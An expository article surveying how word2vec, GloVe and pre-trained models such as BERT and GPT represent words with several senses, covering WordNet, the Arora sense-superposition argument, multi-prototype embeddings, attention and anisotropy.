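# How pre-trained language models represent words with several meanings, compared with static word embeddings

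## Words with several meanings and two kinds of word vector

Language software represents a word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Programs learn these numbers from large amounts of text, and words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. A static embedding, the older kind, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The best-known examples are word2vec and GloVe. A pre-trained language model, such as BERT or GPT, is a neural network that has learned to predict words in text that has no labels for word meanings. It computes a new vector, called a contextual vector, for each occurrence of a word in a text.

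The difference matters most for words with more than one meaning. GloVe has one vector for *bank*, whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, while BERT computes a different one in each sentence. Researchers often conclude that pre-trained models learn the separate meanings of words and that static embeddings do not.

### Homonymy and polysemy

A word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary or a speaker distinguishes for a word. In homonymy, unrelated meanings share one word form, as with a river bank and a savings bank. In polysemy, the senses are related, as with *lamb* for the animal and for its meat. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021) uses short sentences to show three senses of *newspaper*. A newspaper can fire its editor (an organisation), get wet from the rain (an object) or be rather satirical today (its content).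 Polysemy is much more common than homonymy, and most words have it to some degree.

Some polysemy is regular, with different words sharing the same pair of senses. *Chicken* and *lamb* can each mean the animal or its meat, and *bottle* and *glass* can each mean the container or its contents. Other cases are based on metaphor and follow no such pattern, such as *expire*, which can be used of both a person and a bank card.

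The border between homonymy and polysemy depends on what counts as "related", and Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, describes three tests that give different answers. The first is speakers' intuitions, which differ from one person to the next. The second is etymology, which can link senses that no present-day speaker would connect. Even *bank*, the textbook homonym, is doubtful on this test, because both words go back to the same Germanic root, with the financial word coming through the Italian for a moneychanger's bench. The third test, from psychology, is how people store words. In experiments, the meanings of a homonym tend to inhibit one another, which suggests separate entries in memory, whereas the senses of a polysemous word often make one another easier to access, which suggests a single entry. The third test would class as homonyms many words that the older tests class as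 polysemous.

Ratings by ordinary speakers also suggest that similarity between a word's meanings is a matter of degree. Haber and Poesio showed people a word in two sentences and asked them to mark on a slider how similar its meaning was. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with the same sense averaged 0.89 and pairs with unrelated meanings averaged 0.17. Pairs with different but related senses averaged 0.73, much closer to the same-sense pairs than to the unrelated ones, and their ratings varied more from pair to pair than those of the other two groups.

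### WordNet and SemCor

To test a program on word senses, researchers need a fixed list of them, called a sense inventory. For English they mostly use WordNet, a lexical database compiled by experts at Princeton. WordNet groups synonyms that stand for one concept into a synset, and a word with several senses belongs to several synsets. *Dog*, for example, belongs to one synset with *domestic dog* and to another with the verb *chase*. Each synset has a gloss, which is a short dictionary definition, and links to more general concepts. Version 3.0 has 147,306 words and expressions, 117,659 synsets and 206,949 senses (pairings of one word with one synset). The distinctions between senses can be very fine, and researchers dispute how many senses a word really has. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, point out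 that *star* has eight noun senses in version 3.1, two of which refer to a body in space and differ in whether it is visible from Earth at night.

SemCor is a collection of texts in which people labelled words with their WordNet senses. It is the usual training material for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which sense in an inventory a word has in a given sentence. According to Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, its labels cover only about 16% of the senses in WordNet. The senses that do occur are unevenly spread. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) drew ten random SemCor sentences for each of several hundred polysemous words, and a word's most frequent sense accounted for 71% of its sentences on average.

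### How static embeddings learn one vector per word

Word2vec and GloVe are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words occurring in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. If *lamb* and *pork* both appear near *roast* and *gravy*, a program can give them similar vectors from those shared contexts alone.

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec in 2013. Every word in the vocabulary starts with a vector of random numbers. The program then slides a window over the text, taking in one target word and a few words on either side. In the version called skip-gram it uses the target's vector to predict the neighbours; in the version called CBOW it uses the neighbours to predict the target. After each prediction it adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the words actually present become more probable. For skip-gram the probability of a neighbour *c* given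 a target *w* is

P(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(k) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word *k* in the vocabulary. Here v(w) is the vector of the target, u(c) is a second vector that each word has for its role as a neighbour, and the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Since that sum is slow to compute over a large vocabulary, practical versions of the program approximate it.

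GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues at Stanford published in 2014, begins by counting. It records for each pair of words how often they occur near each other in the whole corpus, and then adjusts the vectors until

v(i) · u(j) + a(i) + b(j) ≈ log X(i, j),

where X(i, j) is the count for words *i* and *j*, and a(i) and b(j) are correction terms for the individual words. The two methods have more in common than this suggests. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram training, in its common form, implicitly factorises a table of co-occurrence statistics.

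Both methods use every occurrence of a word to adjust the same vector. "Play a song" and "play tennis" move the vector of *play* in different directions, and *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (Apidianaki, 2023) describes the result as an aggregate over the word's uses. Researchers call this the meaning conflation deficiency. After training, a program looks up each word's vector in a table and gets the same vector whatever sentence the word appears in.

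### How language models compute one vector per occurrence

ELMo, a 2018 model, was the first widely used model to produce contextual word vectors rather than static ones, although it was not quite the first of its kind. It processes a sentence one word at a time, both forwards and backwards, and keeps a running summary of the words so far. A word's vector comes from the state of the network at that word, so it changes with the sentence. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) describes two families of much deeper models that followed. Both use the transformer, a 2017 network design whose central calculation, attention, lets the vector at each position take in information from other positions.

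BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked language model. During training, it learns to predict randomly hidden words from the text on both sides. In "she paid the cheque in at the ___", the words before the gap make *bank* likely. BERT also learns to predict whether two sentences were next to each other in the original text. After training, a researcher can feed in any sentence and read off a vector for each word. BERT first splits the text into words and pieces of words and looks up a starting vector for each piece in a table, much as a static embedding would. It adds information about position, then uses the context to recompute all the vectors in a series of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger.

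GPT-type models predict the next word from the words before it, so the vector at a word depends only on that word and the preceding text, as *Everyone Was Right* (2026) notes in an analysis of such models. The vector at *match*, for example, is the same in "The match burned my fingers" and "The match ended without a winner", and only the vectors of later words can reflect which meaning is intended. Haber and Poesio tried GPT-2 on sentences that began with "The" and the ambiguous word, but had to exclude the model because it produced identical vectors for that word whatever came next.

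Each layer of the model produces its own vector for a word, so "one vector per occurrence" is also a simplification. Researchers have to choose a layer or combine several. Loureiro and Jorge, for instance, add up the top four layers of BERT. When the model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' vectors. Two studies of the same model may therefore use rather different vectors.

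### Comparing vectors and probing them

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where |x| is the length of x. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, since length makes no difference.

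Garí Soler and Apidianaki apply the measure to ten occurrences of one word and average the cosine over all pairs, a score known as self-similarity. A static embedding always scores 1 because all ten vectors are identical. A contextual model scores lower, but a low score does not by itself mean that the word has several senses, because any change of context moves the vector somewhat. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, also reports that the model's vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even two random words look fairly similar. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means little without knowing the typical cosine for the layer it came from.

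Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors to find out what information they contain. To probe for the senses of *bank*, researchers would collect vectors from sentences with known senses, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If it does well, the vectors contain something that separates the senses, but this does not show that the model itself uses that information. Nor does a poor result show that the information is missing. Rogers and colleagues add that a more complex probe may recover more information, but that this makes it unclear how much of the result is due to the original model.

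### The claim and the evidence for it

Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2024) state the common view clearly in *Construction Grammar and Language Models*, a handbook chapter for linguists who study grammatical patterns as pairings of form and meaning. They write that pre-trained models acquire "a good estimation of the different senses of words" from their training, and that GloVe and word2vec do not. They cite three studies for this and two more on gains in word sense disambiguation. They add that the distinctions in the models are not clear-cut and depend partly on syntax and sentiment. In one study they describe, uses of "arms" for the arms of a person in handcuffs and for the arms that lift up a loved one fell into different groups.

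The five studies support the claim to different degrees. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that BERT's vectors vary less across sentences for words with one sense than for words with many, which is direct evidence that the vectors reflect polysemy. Haber and Poesio's results were mixed. The larger version of BERT separated homonyms and some kinds of polysemy with confidence but consistently failed on other kinds. Loureiro and Jorge, and later Loureiro and colleagues in *LMMS Reloaded*, used BERT for disambiguation. They averaged its vectors over the SemCor occurrences of each sense, then gave each new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. The method beat earlier systems, but it depends on WordNet for the list of senses and SemCor for the labelled examples, as well as on BERT for the vectors that make those examples useful.

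The remaining study, *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020), fits the claim least. It tested how much information BERT models for six languages contain about words in general, apart from any particular sentence. It reduced each word to a single vector, either by feeding in the word alone or by averaging its vectors over 10 or 100 sentences. This turns BERT into a static embedding, and an average over 100 occurrences of *bank* mixes the river and financial senses just as GloVe does.

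Vulić and colleagues tested these vectors on five tasks. The three tasks within a single language were matching human ratings of word similarity, completing analogies, and recognising relations such as synonymy or part and whole. The two across languages were finding translations and retrieving documents. The researchers compared the vectors with those from fastText, a successor of word2vec that also uses parts of words. The best BERT vectors did better than fastText on similarity in English, Finnish and Chinese, on English analogies and on lexical relations, but fastText did better overall on the two cross-language tasks. The researchers caution that the comparison is not strictly fair because the models had learned from different texts.

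None of the tasks requires identifying which sense a word has. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also object that such tasks were not designed for polysemy. The differences between layers also have little to do with distinguishing senses. On English word similarity, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for vectors from BERT's first layer and 0.39 for the last, so the vectors did best before most of the layers had added context. The study is good evidence that BERT holds a great deal of general knowledge about words, but it does not test how BERT and static embeddings differ in representing senses.

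The claim that a model learns the senses of words can mean three things: that it stores information about the senses somewhere, that it identifies the right sense in a given sentence, or that it distinguishes the same senses people do.

A dictionary entry for *bank* stores both meanings without needing context to select one. A static vector could in principle do the same, since a mixture of meanings can keep traces of each. Having one vector per word therefore does not show that GloVe and word2vec lack this information, which has to be tested by experiment.

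Identifying which sense of a word is meant requires context, and a static vector alone can't do this because it is the same in every sentence. But a program can combine the static vectors of all the words in a sentence into a representation that varies with context, so a fair comparison with pre-trained models is less one-sided than it seems. Haber and Poesio used word2vec this way to obtain a baseline.

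A model may also distinguish the senses of a word differently from people. It might group the word's occurrences consistently by topic or grammar, but those groups might not match the senses that speakers recognise. It might also choose the correct WordNet label nearly every time but represent the two related senses of *lamb* as being as far apart as the two unrelated meanings of *match*. High disambiguation scores would not reveal this, since they measure how often the labels are correct, not how closely the senses are related.

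## What a single static vector holds about a word's senses

Adding or averaging vectors can preserve information about each of them. If we add the vector of a clothing word to the vector of a sports word, the sum still points partly towards each, and anyone who knows the two directions can work out how much of each it contains. The vector that word2vec or GloVe learns for *tie* could preserve the word's senses in the same way. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) gave a mathematical argument that it does, and then tested it.

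### A weighted sum of sense vectors

The argument begins with a thought experiment. Suppose someone went through the whole training corpus and relabelled every *tie* as *tie1* (the garment), *tie2* (the drawn match) or *tie3* (the act of fastening). They could then train a separate vector for each label, keeping the vectors of all other words fixed. Arora and colleagues argue that the ordinary vector of *tie* is close to a weighted sum of these three sense vectors:

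v(tie) ≈ a₁ v(tie1) + a₂ v(tie2) + a₃ v(tie3),

where none of the weights is negative. This is not obvious, because word2vec and GloVe reach their vectors through a long series of non-linear adjustments and never compute an average of senses.

The derivation uses a simplified model of how text comes about. Each short window of text has a topic, represented by a vector d whose direction and length are random (it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ). A word *w* appears in the window with probability

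P(w | d) = exp(d · v(w)) / Z(d),

where Z(d) is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. Words whose vectors point in the same direction as the topic are therefore much more likely to appear. Given the topic, the *n* words in the window are independent of one another, so word order and grammar play no part. The last assumption is that Z(d) depends only on the length of d, which is roughly true if the word vectors spread out fairly evenly in all directions.

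The proof estimates the topic of the windows around *w* in two ways. If we know only that *w* occurs in a window, Bayes' rule gives an expected topic of (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v(w), where I is the identity matrix. If we know all *n* words, the expected topic is (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors. The average of this second estimate over all windows containing *w* must equal the first. Rearranging gives

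v(w) ≈ A m(w), with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹,

where m(w) is the average of all the word vectors in the windows around *w*. The matrix A is the same for every word. In practice it mostly shrinks the directions that very common words such as *with* and *the* have in common.

The result about senses follows quickly. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, a fraction f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of its windows belongs to the first sense. Those windows, averaged on their own, would give the vector of that sense. The average over all the windows is therefore

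v(w) ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v(s₁) + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v(s₂).

If a word has one sense that occurs 900 times and another that occurs 100 times, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the two sense vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the word's vector has length √(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.906. Its cosine with the common sense is 0.9/0.906, about 0.99, and its cosine with the rare sense is 0.1/0.906, about 0.11. If both senses were equally frequent, both cosines would be 0.71. On this account, a static vector contains every sense of a word, but a rare sense contributes little to it. A cosine of 0.11 is hard to distinguish from chance, because the cosines of random directions in 300 dimensions vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

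### Tests on artificial and real words

Real text breaks the model's assumptions, so Arora and colleagues checked its consequences separately. They first fitted the matrix A on two thirds of a vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining words from their contexts in Wikipedia. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix.

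Testing the formula for senses is harder, because nobody has labelled the senses in a corpus large enough to train good embeddings. The researchers made their own ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing every occurrence of either word in a pair with one invented word, called a pseudoword. They then treated the original words' vectors as the true sense vectors. Others have since used pseudowords to study how language models learn senses during training. For GloVe, the average cosine between the formula's predicted vector and the trained one was 0.91 with both 10 and 1,000 pseudowords. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pseudowords, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. Some of that drop is an artefact, because once most of a pseudoword's neighbours are also pseudowords, the original vectors no longer represent its senses well. The researchers' own embedding method scored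 lower, at 0.90, 0.72 and 0.75 for the same three numbers of pseudowords.

Pseudowords combine two random words, so they resemble homonyms much more than polysemous words like *lamb*. For real words, the researchers built an approximate vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and example sentences, then measured the cosine between the word's own vector and the nearest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for skip-gram, whereas a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest weighted sum of three others. This is weaker evidence than the pseudowords provide, since a vector that reflected only one sense could also have a high cosine.

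### Recovering the senses by sparse coding

Even if the formula is right, it is not enough to recover the senses, because one vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by decomposing the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary at once, using a shared set of directions. The garment sense of *tie* should lie near a direction that also helps to make up *shoe* and *jacket*.

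The technique is called sparse coding, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for meaningful directions inside language models, are a later relative of it. A program searches for *m* vectors of length 1, called atoms, so that for every word

v(w) = Σ a(w, j) A(j) + error,

where A(j) is the *j*-th atom and at most *k* of a word's weights a(w, j) differ from zero. The program alternates between improving the atoms and improving the weights, and tries to make the total squared error as small as possible. About 2,000 atoms with at most five per word worked best. Since 2,000 atoms have to serve the whole vocabulary, many words must share each of them.

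The meaning of an atom can be read from the words nearest to it. These are the five atoms that the program found for *tie* and for *spring*, with three of the nearest words for each:

| Atom | *tie* | *spring* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| 2 | season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
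| 4 | wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, warm |

The atoms for *tie* include the garment and the drawn match, and those for *spring* include the metal coil, the source of water and the season. But the match takes up two atoms and the season two or three, and the opera atom has no obvious connection with *tie*. The researchers acknowledge that the last atom or two are often mistakes. Allowing more atoms per word does not help much, because a word's squared weights add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so additional atoms tend to have small weights that look like noise.

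The atoms are also much coarser than dictionary senses. An atom is closer to a topic, such as clothing or football results, than to a definition. In a later project, *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, Khodak, Risteski, Arora and colleagues (2017) report that atoms become repetitive if the program looks for more than a few thousand, far fewer than the number of synsets in WordNet.

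Arora and colleagues tested how well the method captured senses that people recognise, using what they called a police lineup. College students chose eight related words for each of 704 WordNet senses of 200 ambiguous words. For the animal sense of *bat*, the eight included *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave*. The program received an ambiguous word and 20 of these lists, some for that word and the rest for other words, and had to pick out the lists that matched. When it picked four lists each time, 65% of its choices were correct (precision) and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random picks would be correct about 18% of the time. The program did about as well as non-native speakers, who were graduate students in science and engineering with 7 to 10 years of English.

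This shows that the vectors hold much of the information, though the task is easier than finding senses from scratch because the correct lists are among the options and most of the wrong ones concern something quite different. The atoms alone were also too coarse, so the program had to use the original word vector as well.

### Semantic classes in Wikipedia

Sparse coding receives no labelled examples of senses. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) measured how much a vector contains more directly, by training probes on labelled data. Their labels came from Wikipedia links. When an editor links the word *apple* to the page on the fruit, that occurrence belongs to the class *food*, and a link to the page on the company places it in *organization*. They used 34 such classes as a stand-in for senses. Half of the words in their test set belonged to one class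 and half to more than one.

They trained skip-gram vectors on 550 million words of this text without showing the program the classes. For each class, they then trained a classifier to judge from a word's vector alone whether the word ever belonged to that class. For *apple*, the correct answers include both *food* and *organization*. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect answers. With a small neural network as the classifier, skip-gram vectors scored about 0.79, against 0.27 for random guesses that followed the frequency of each class. A linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary through the vector space, scored 0.72 to 0.75, so some of the information is hard to extract that way.

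The researchers also trained a separate vector for each class of a word, such as *apple* the food and *apple* the company, and added these vectors together in two ways. The score was about 0.75 when the sum weighted each sense by its frequency, as in the formula of Arora and colleagues, and about 0.83 when it weighted all senses equally. Ordinary skip-gram vectors scored between the two, which suggests that real training gives rare senses somewhat more weight than the formula does, but less than an equal share.

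An equally weighted sum is also a single vector of the same size, so its higher score means that one vector can hold several senses, and that much of the loss in ordinary embeddings arises because training favours frequent senses. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that a class became much harder to detect once it accounted for less than about 30% of a word's occurrences. At that level, the classifiers still recognised about 90% of classes from the equally weighted sums.

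In a further test, a classifier predicted from a word's vector alone whether the word had more than one class. It was correct for 81.2% of words, compared with 64.8% for a classifier given only the word's frequency. The vector-based classifier was almost always correct for words with six or more classes. So a static vector contains information about whether a word is ambiguous, as well as about what it can mean.

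Losing the rare senses did little harm in practice. The researchers tried the vectors on five tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews and classifying names in context, and the equally weighted sums never did better than the frequency-weighted ones. On the names task, the equally weighted sums scored 61.6 and the frequency-weighted ones scored 65.4. *Friday* is nearly always a day but is also the name of a mountain, and equal weights led the program to label it a location in a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday. The standard tasks of the time rarely needed an uncommon sense, so good results on them do not show that a static vector represents all of a word's senses well.

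These classes are broad, and many cover names of people, places and organisations. Two senses in the same class count as one. The study therefore shows that static vectors can separate a fruit from a company, but it provides little evidence about finer distinctions, such as the two astronomical senses of *star*.

### Several vectors per word

Well before these studies, other researchers had concluded that one vector per word was not enough and tried using several. Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, illustrated the problem with *club*, which is similar to both *bat* and *association*. If distances between vectors represent similarity, *bat* and *association* can be no further apart than the distance from *bat* to *club* plus the distance from *club* to *association*. An ambiguous word therefore pulls the vectors of unrelated words together,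 even if those words have only one sense each. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, describe the same effect for *pollen* and *refinery*, which both resemble *plant*.

Reisinger and Mooney clustered the contexts in which a word occurs and gave the word one vector per cluster, the average of the contexts in it. These vectors recorded weighted counts of neighbouring words, since word2vec did not yet exist. For a sentence about a prisoner's cell, the word most similar to *cell* was *protein* when *cell* had a single vector and *incarcerated* when it had several. People who compared the two methods' suggestions preferred those from the method with several vectors when the word was used in one of its less common senses. They had no significant preference when it was used in its most common sense, as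 one would expect if a single vector mainly reflects that sense.

The clusters need not match dictionary senses, and the researchers did not assume they would. One cluster for *position* contained sentences about hurricanes. Someone also has to choose how many clusters each word should have, and if there are too many, some contain only a few odd sentences.

Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, applied this idea to embeddings learned by a neural network. They first trained one vector per word and used those vectors to represent the context of each occurrence, taking five words on either side. They then clustered each word's contexts into ten groups, labelled every occurrence with its group, and trained again to get a separate vector for each group. One of the vectors for *bank* was close to *corporation* and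 *insurance*, and another was close to *shore* and *coast*.

Neelakantan and colleagues combined the clustering and the training. Whenever their program reaches an occurrence of a word *w*, it averages the vectors of the surrounding words and chooses the sense

s = argmax over k of cos(μ(w, k), average context vector),

where μ(w, k) is the centre of the *k*-th cluster of contexts seen so far. It then adjusts only the vector of that sense. In one version, the program creates a new sense whenever a context is too unlike all the existing clusters, so different words can end up with different numbers of senses. Training took about 6 hours, compared with a week for the earlier method.

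For each occurrence of a word in a sentence, all three methods need a separate step to choose among the word's vectors, in which they compare the surrounding words with the clusters. Huang and colleagues created a test that shows how well this works. It has 2,003 pairs of words in sentences, with human ratings of how similar the two words are in meaning. In 241 pairs the two words are the same, so a model with one vector per word always gives them the highest possible similarity, regardless of the sentences. The table shows the correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. The figure for choosing a single sense with the vectors of Huang and colleagues comes from Neelakantan and colleagues.

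| How the model compares two words | Huang and colleagues | Neelakantan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per word | 58.6 | 65.3 |
| Several vectors, ignoring context | 62.8 | 67.2 |
| Several vectors, weighted by fit with the context | 65.7 | 69.3 |
| Only the vector that best fits the context | 26.1 | 57.3 |

Giving each word several vectors helped a little even when the program averaged over all of them without using the sentences, and weighting them by context helped a little more. Choosing just one of a word's several vectors was worse than giving each word a single vector, probably because a wrong choice discards the correct sense, whereas a weighted average keeps some of it.

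Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, found that giving each word several vectors improved part-of-speech tagging and the identification of semantic relations, but not named entity recognition or some forms of sentiment analysis.

### Storing a sense and selecting one

If an ordinary vector already contains a word's senses, a program might not need separate sense vectors and could use the context to select the right sense. Kober, Weeds and colleagues (2017) tried this in *One Representation per Word* by adding the word2vec vectors of the surrounding words to the ambiguous word's vector. In their test, a program has to pick, from several sentences, the one that uses an ambiguous word in the same sense as a given sentence. For *black* in "black smear campaign", the right answer is a sentence about black hatred, and the wrong ones are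 about a black mood, black humour and black coffee.

For nouns with two senses, adding up the vectors was correct 73% of the time, compared with 47% for the random baseline. A model that already had a separate vector for each sense reached 69%. With five senses, the two methods scored 57% and 53%, respectively. Separate sense vectors offered no advantage for nouns in this test, although they did slightly better on adjectives with two senses.

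The ambiguous word's vector is the same in all the sentences, so any difference between them must come from the other words. The experiment therefore does not show that the context extracted the right sense from that vector. Just counting the words that two contexts had in common gave 62% for nouns with two senses. The same reservation applies to another of the researchers' examples. The sum of *river* and *bank* is close to *creek* and *lake*, while the sum of *bank* and *account* is close to *accounts* and *citibank*. But *river* and *account* would probably each have led to similar neighbours without *bank*. The experiment shows that static vectors are enough to tell many senses apart in context, but it is less clear how much of the information comes from the ambiguous word.

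Arora and colleagues made more explicit use of what the word's own vector stores. They took the atoms that sparse coding had found for the word, and estimated how probable each one was in a given sentence:

P(atom | context, word) ∝ P(atom | word) · P(atom | context) / P(atom).

The first factor comes from the weights in the word's vector and reflects how common each sense is overall. The second comes from the surrounding words. If *tie* appears near *shirt* and *collar*, the clothing atom becomes more probable and the football atoms less so. The program then adds up the atoms in proportion to their probabilities, which produces a different vector for each sentence. On the similarity test of Huang and colleagues, these vectors reached a correlation of 65.2, compared with 62.2 for the cosine of plain skip-gram vectors and 65.7 for their specially trained sense vectors.

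A static vector by itself can supply only the first factor in that formula. A program can use the vector to detect that *tie* is sometimes a garment and sometimes a result, and to estimate roughly how often, but the estimate is the same for every sentence. To select a sense, the program also needs the second factor, which it must calculate using other words.

Contextual models build such a calculation into the network, and they soon outperformed methods that use several vectors per word. But the starting vectors that these models look up still mix a word's senses together, as Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer (2021) point out in *PolyLM*. A single starting vector represents *right* as both the opposite of *left* and the opposite of *wrong*, and the later layers have to separate the two senses.

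## How a transformer separates the senses of a word

The table of starting vectors in a transformer such as BERT or GPT is itself a static embedding, so any difference between two uses of *bank* has to come from the layers above it. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, write the whole model as a chain of functions. For a model with 12 layers, in simplified notation, the chain is

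prediction = P(T₁₂(… T₂(T₁(E(w))) …)),

where E looks up the starting vector of word *w*, T₁ to T₁₂ are the layers, and P turns the final vector into probabilities for words. The formula follows a single word, but each layer also draws on the vectors of the other words in the text.

The starting vectors already contain a good deal of information about meaning. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the starting vectors of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, into 200 clusters. The clusters reflected many kinds of meaning, as well as properties that psychologists measure, such as how concrete a word is and the age at which people learn it.

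### Attention as a mixture of vectors

Attention is the step that brings in the context. At each position *i*, a layer multiplies the current vector by three matrices that the model learned in training. This gives a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d),

where *d* is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over every position *m* that *i* can draw on. In BERT these are all the positions in the text. In GPT they are only *i* itself and the positions before it. The weights add up to 1, and the output of attention is the weighted sum of the values, Σ a(i, j) v(j). The layer multiplies this sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector already at position *i*. Each layer has several sets of these matrices, known as attention heads, which work side by side.

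A toy example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Let the first number stand for money and the second for landscape, with *bank* at (0.5, 0.5), *deposit* at (1, 0) and *river* at (0, 1). If we leave out the matrices and let *bank* give a weight of 0.6 to the context word and 0.4 to itself, the results are

with *deposit*: 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.2)

with *river*: 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.8).

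The cosine between the two vectors for *bank* was 1 at the start and is now 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. If a second layer repeats the calculation with the same weights, the vectors become (0.92, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.92), and their cosine falls to 0.17.

For a real model to pick out *deposit* as the useful context word for *bank*, the query at *bank* must match the key of *deposit* better than it matches the keys of *the* or *yesterday*. The value matrix determines which properties of *deposit* are passed to *bank*. After attention, each layer also applies a feed-forward network to every position separately. Each neuron in this network computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the position's vector and passes it through a non-linear function. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 layers.

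The toy calculation would move any other word at (0.5, 0.5) in the same way, even one with a single meaning, so movement alone is not evidence of separate senses.

### How far context moves a word's vector

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary with context in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The study used sentences from a collection for testing sentence similarity, in which words such as *dog* occur in many contexts. For each layer, Ethayarajh calculated a word's self-similarity, which is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for its occurrences. Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, most sharply in GPT-2, so a word's vectors depended more on context in higher layers.

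The words whose vectors varied most, those with the lowest self-similarity, included *the*, *of*, *and* and *to*, which occur in a great variety of sentences but have few senses. Ethayarajh concluded that variety of context, rather than the number of senses, drives most of the variation. Garí Soler and Apidianaki later found that BERT's vectors vary less for words with one sense than for words with many. The two findings are compatible, since both factors can affect how much a word's vectors vary.

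The models also differed in how alike the words of a sentence became. Simple mixing, as in the toy example, should make them more alike from layer to layer, which is what happened in ELMo. In BERT, they mostly became less alike in higher layers, although they remained more alike than random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words. Evidently, the transformers passed information between words more selectively than the toy calculation does.

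In an example from a Stanford AI Lab summary, BERT could represent *mouse* with one vector for the rodent and one for the device, or with a different vector for every sentence. If it had exactly two vectors, every occurrence of the word would lie at one of two points. All the variation would fall along the line between them, so a single direction would explain 100% of the variance. Ethayarajh found that the best single direction explained less than 5% on average, in every layer of all three models. So the models do not just choose from a short list of sense vectors. The vectors could still form one group around each sense, with a lot of variation inside each group.

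### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh had to correct these measurements because the models' vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property that researchers call anisotropy. In an evenly spread space, two random words have an average cosine of about 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two occurrences of *dog* with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words in each layer:

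adjusted self-similarity = self-similarity − average cosine of random words.

Later work showed that this correction was not enough. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into the contributions of each number, or dimension, in the vectors, and found that between one and five of the 768 dimensions accounted for most of it. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. That dimension averaged 180 in the final layer, while the others averaged close to 0.

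Even one such dimension can hide a large difference. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If we give both a third number, 10, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, even though their first two numbers haven't changed.

Timkey and van Schijndel called these "rogue dimensions". Rogue dimensions also determine which pairs of words look similar. When the researchers removed one dimension from BERT's 11th layer, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. In word2vec, removing the top dimension made almost no difference. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Removing them from GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

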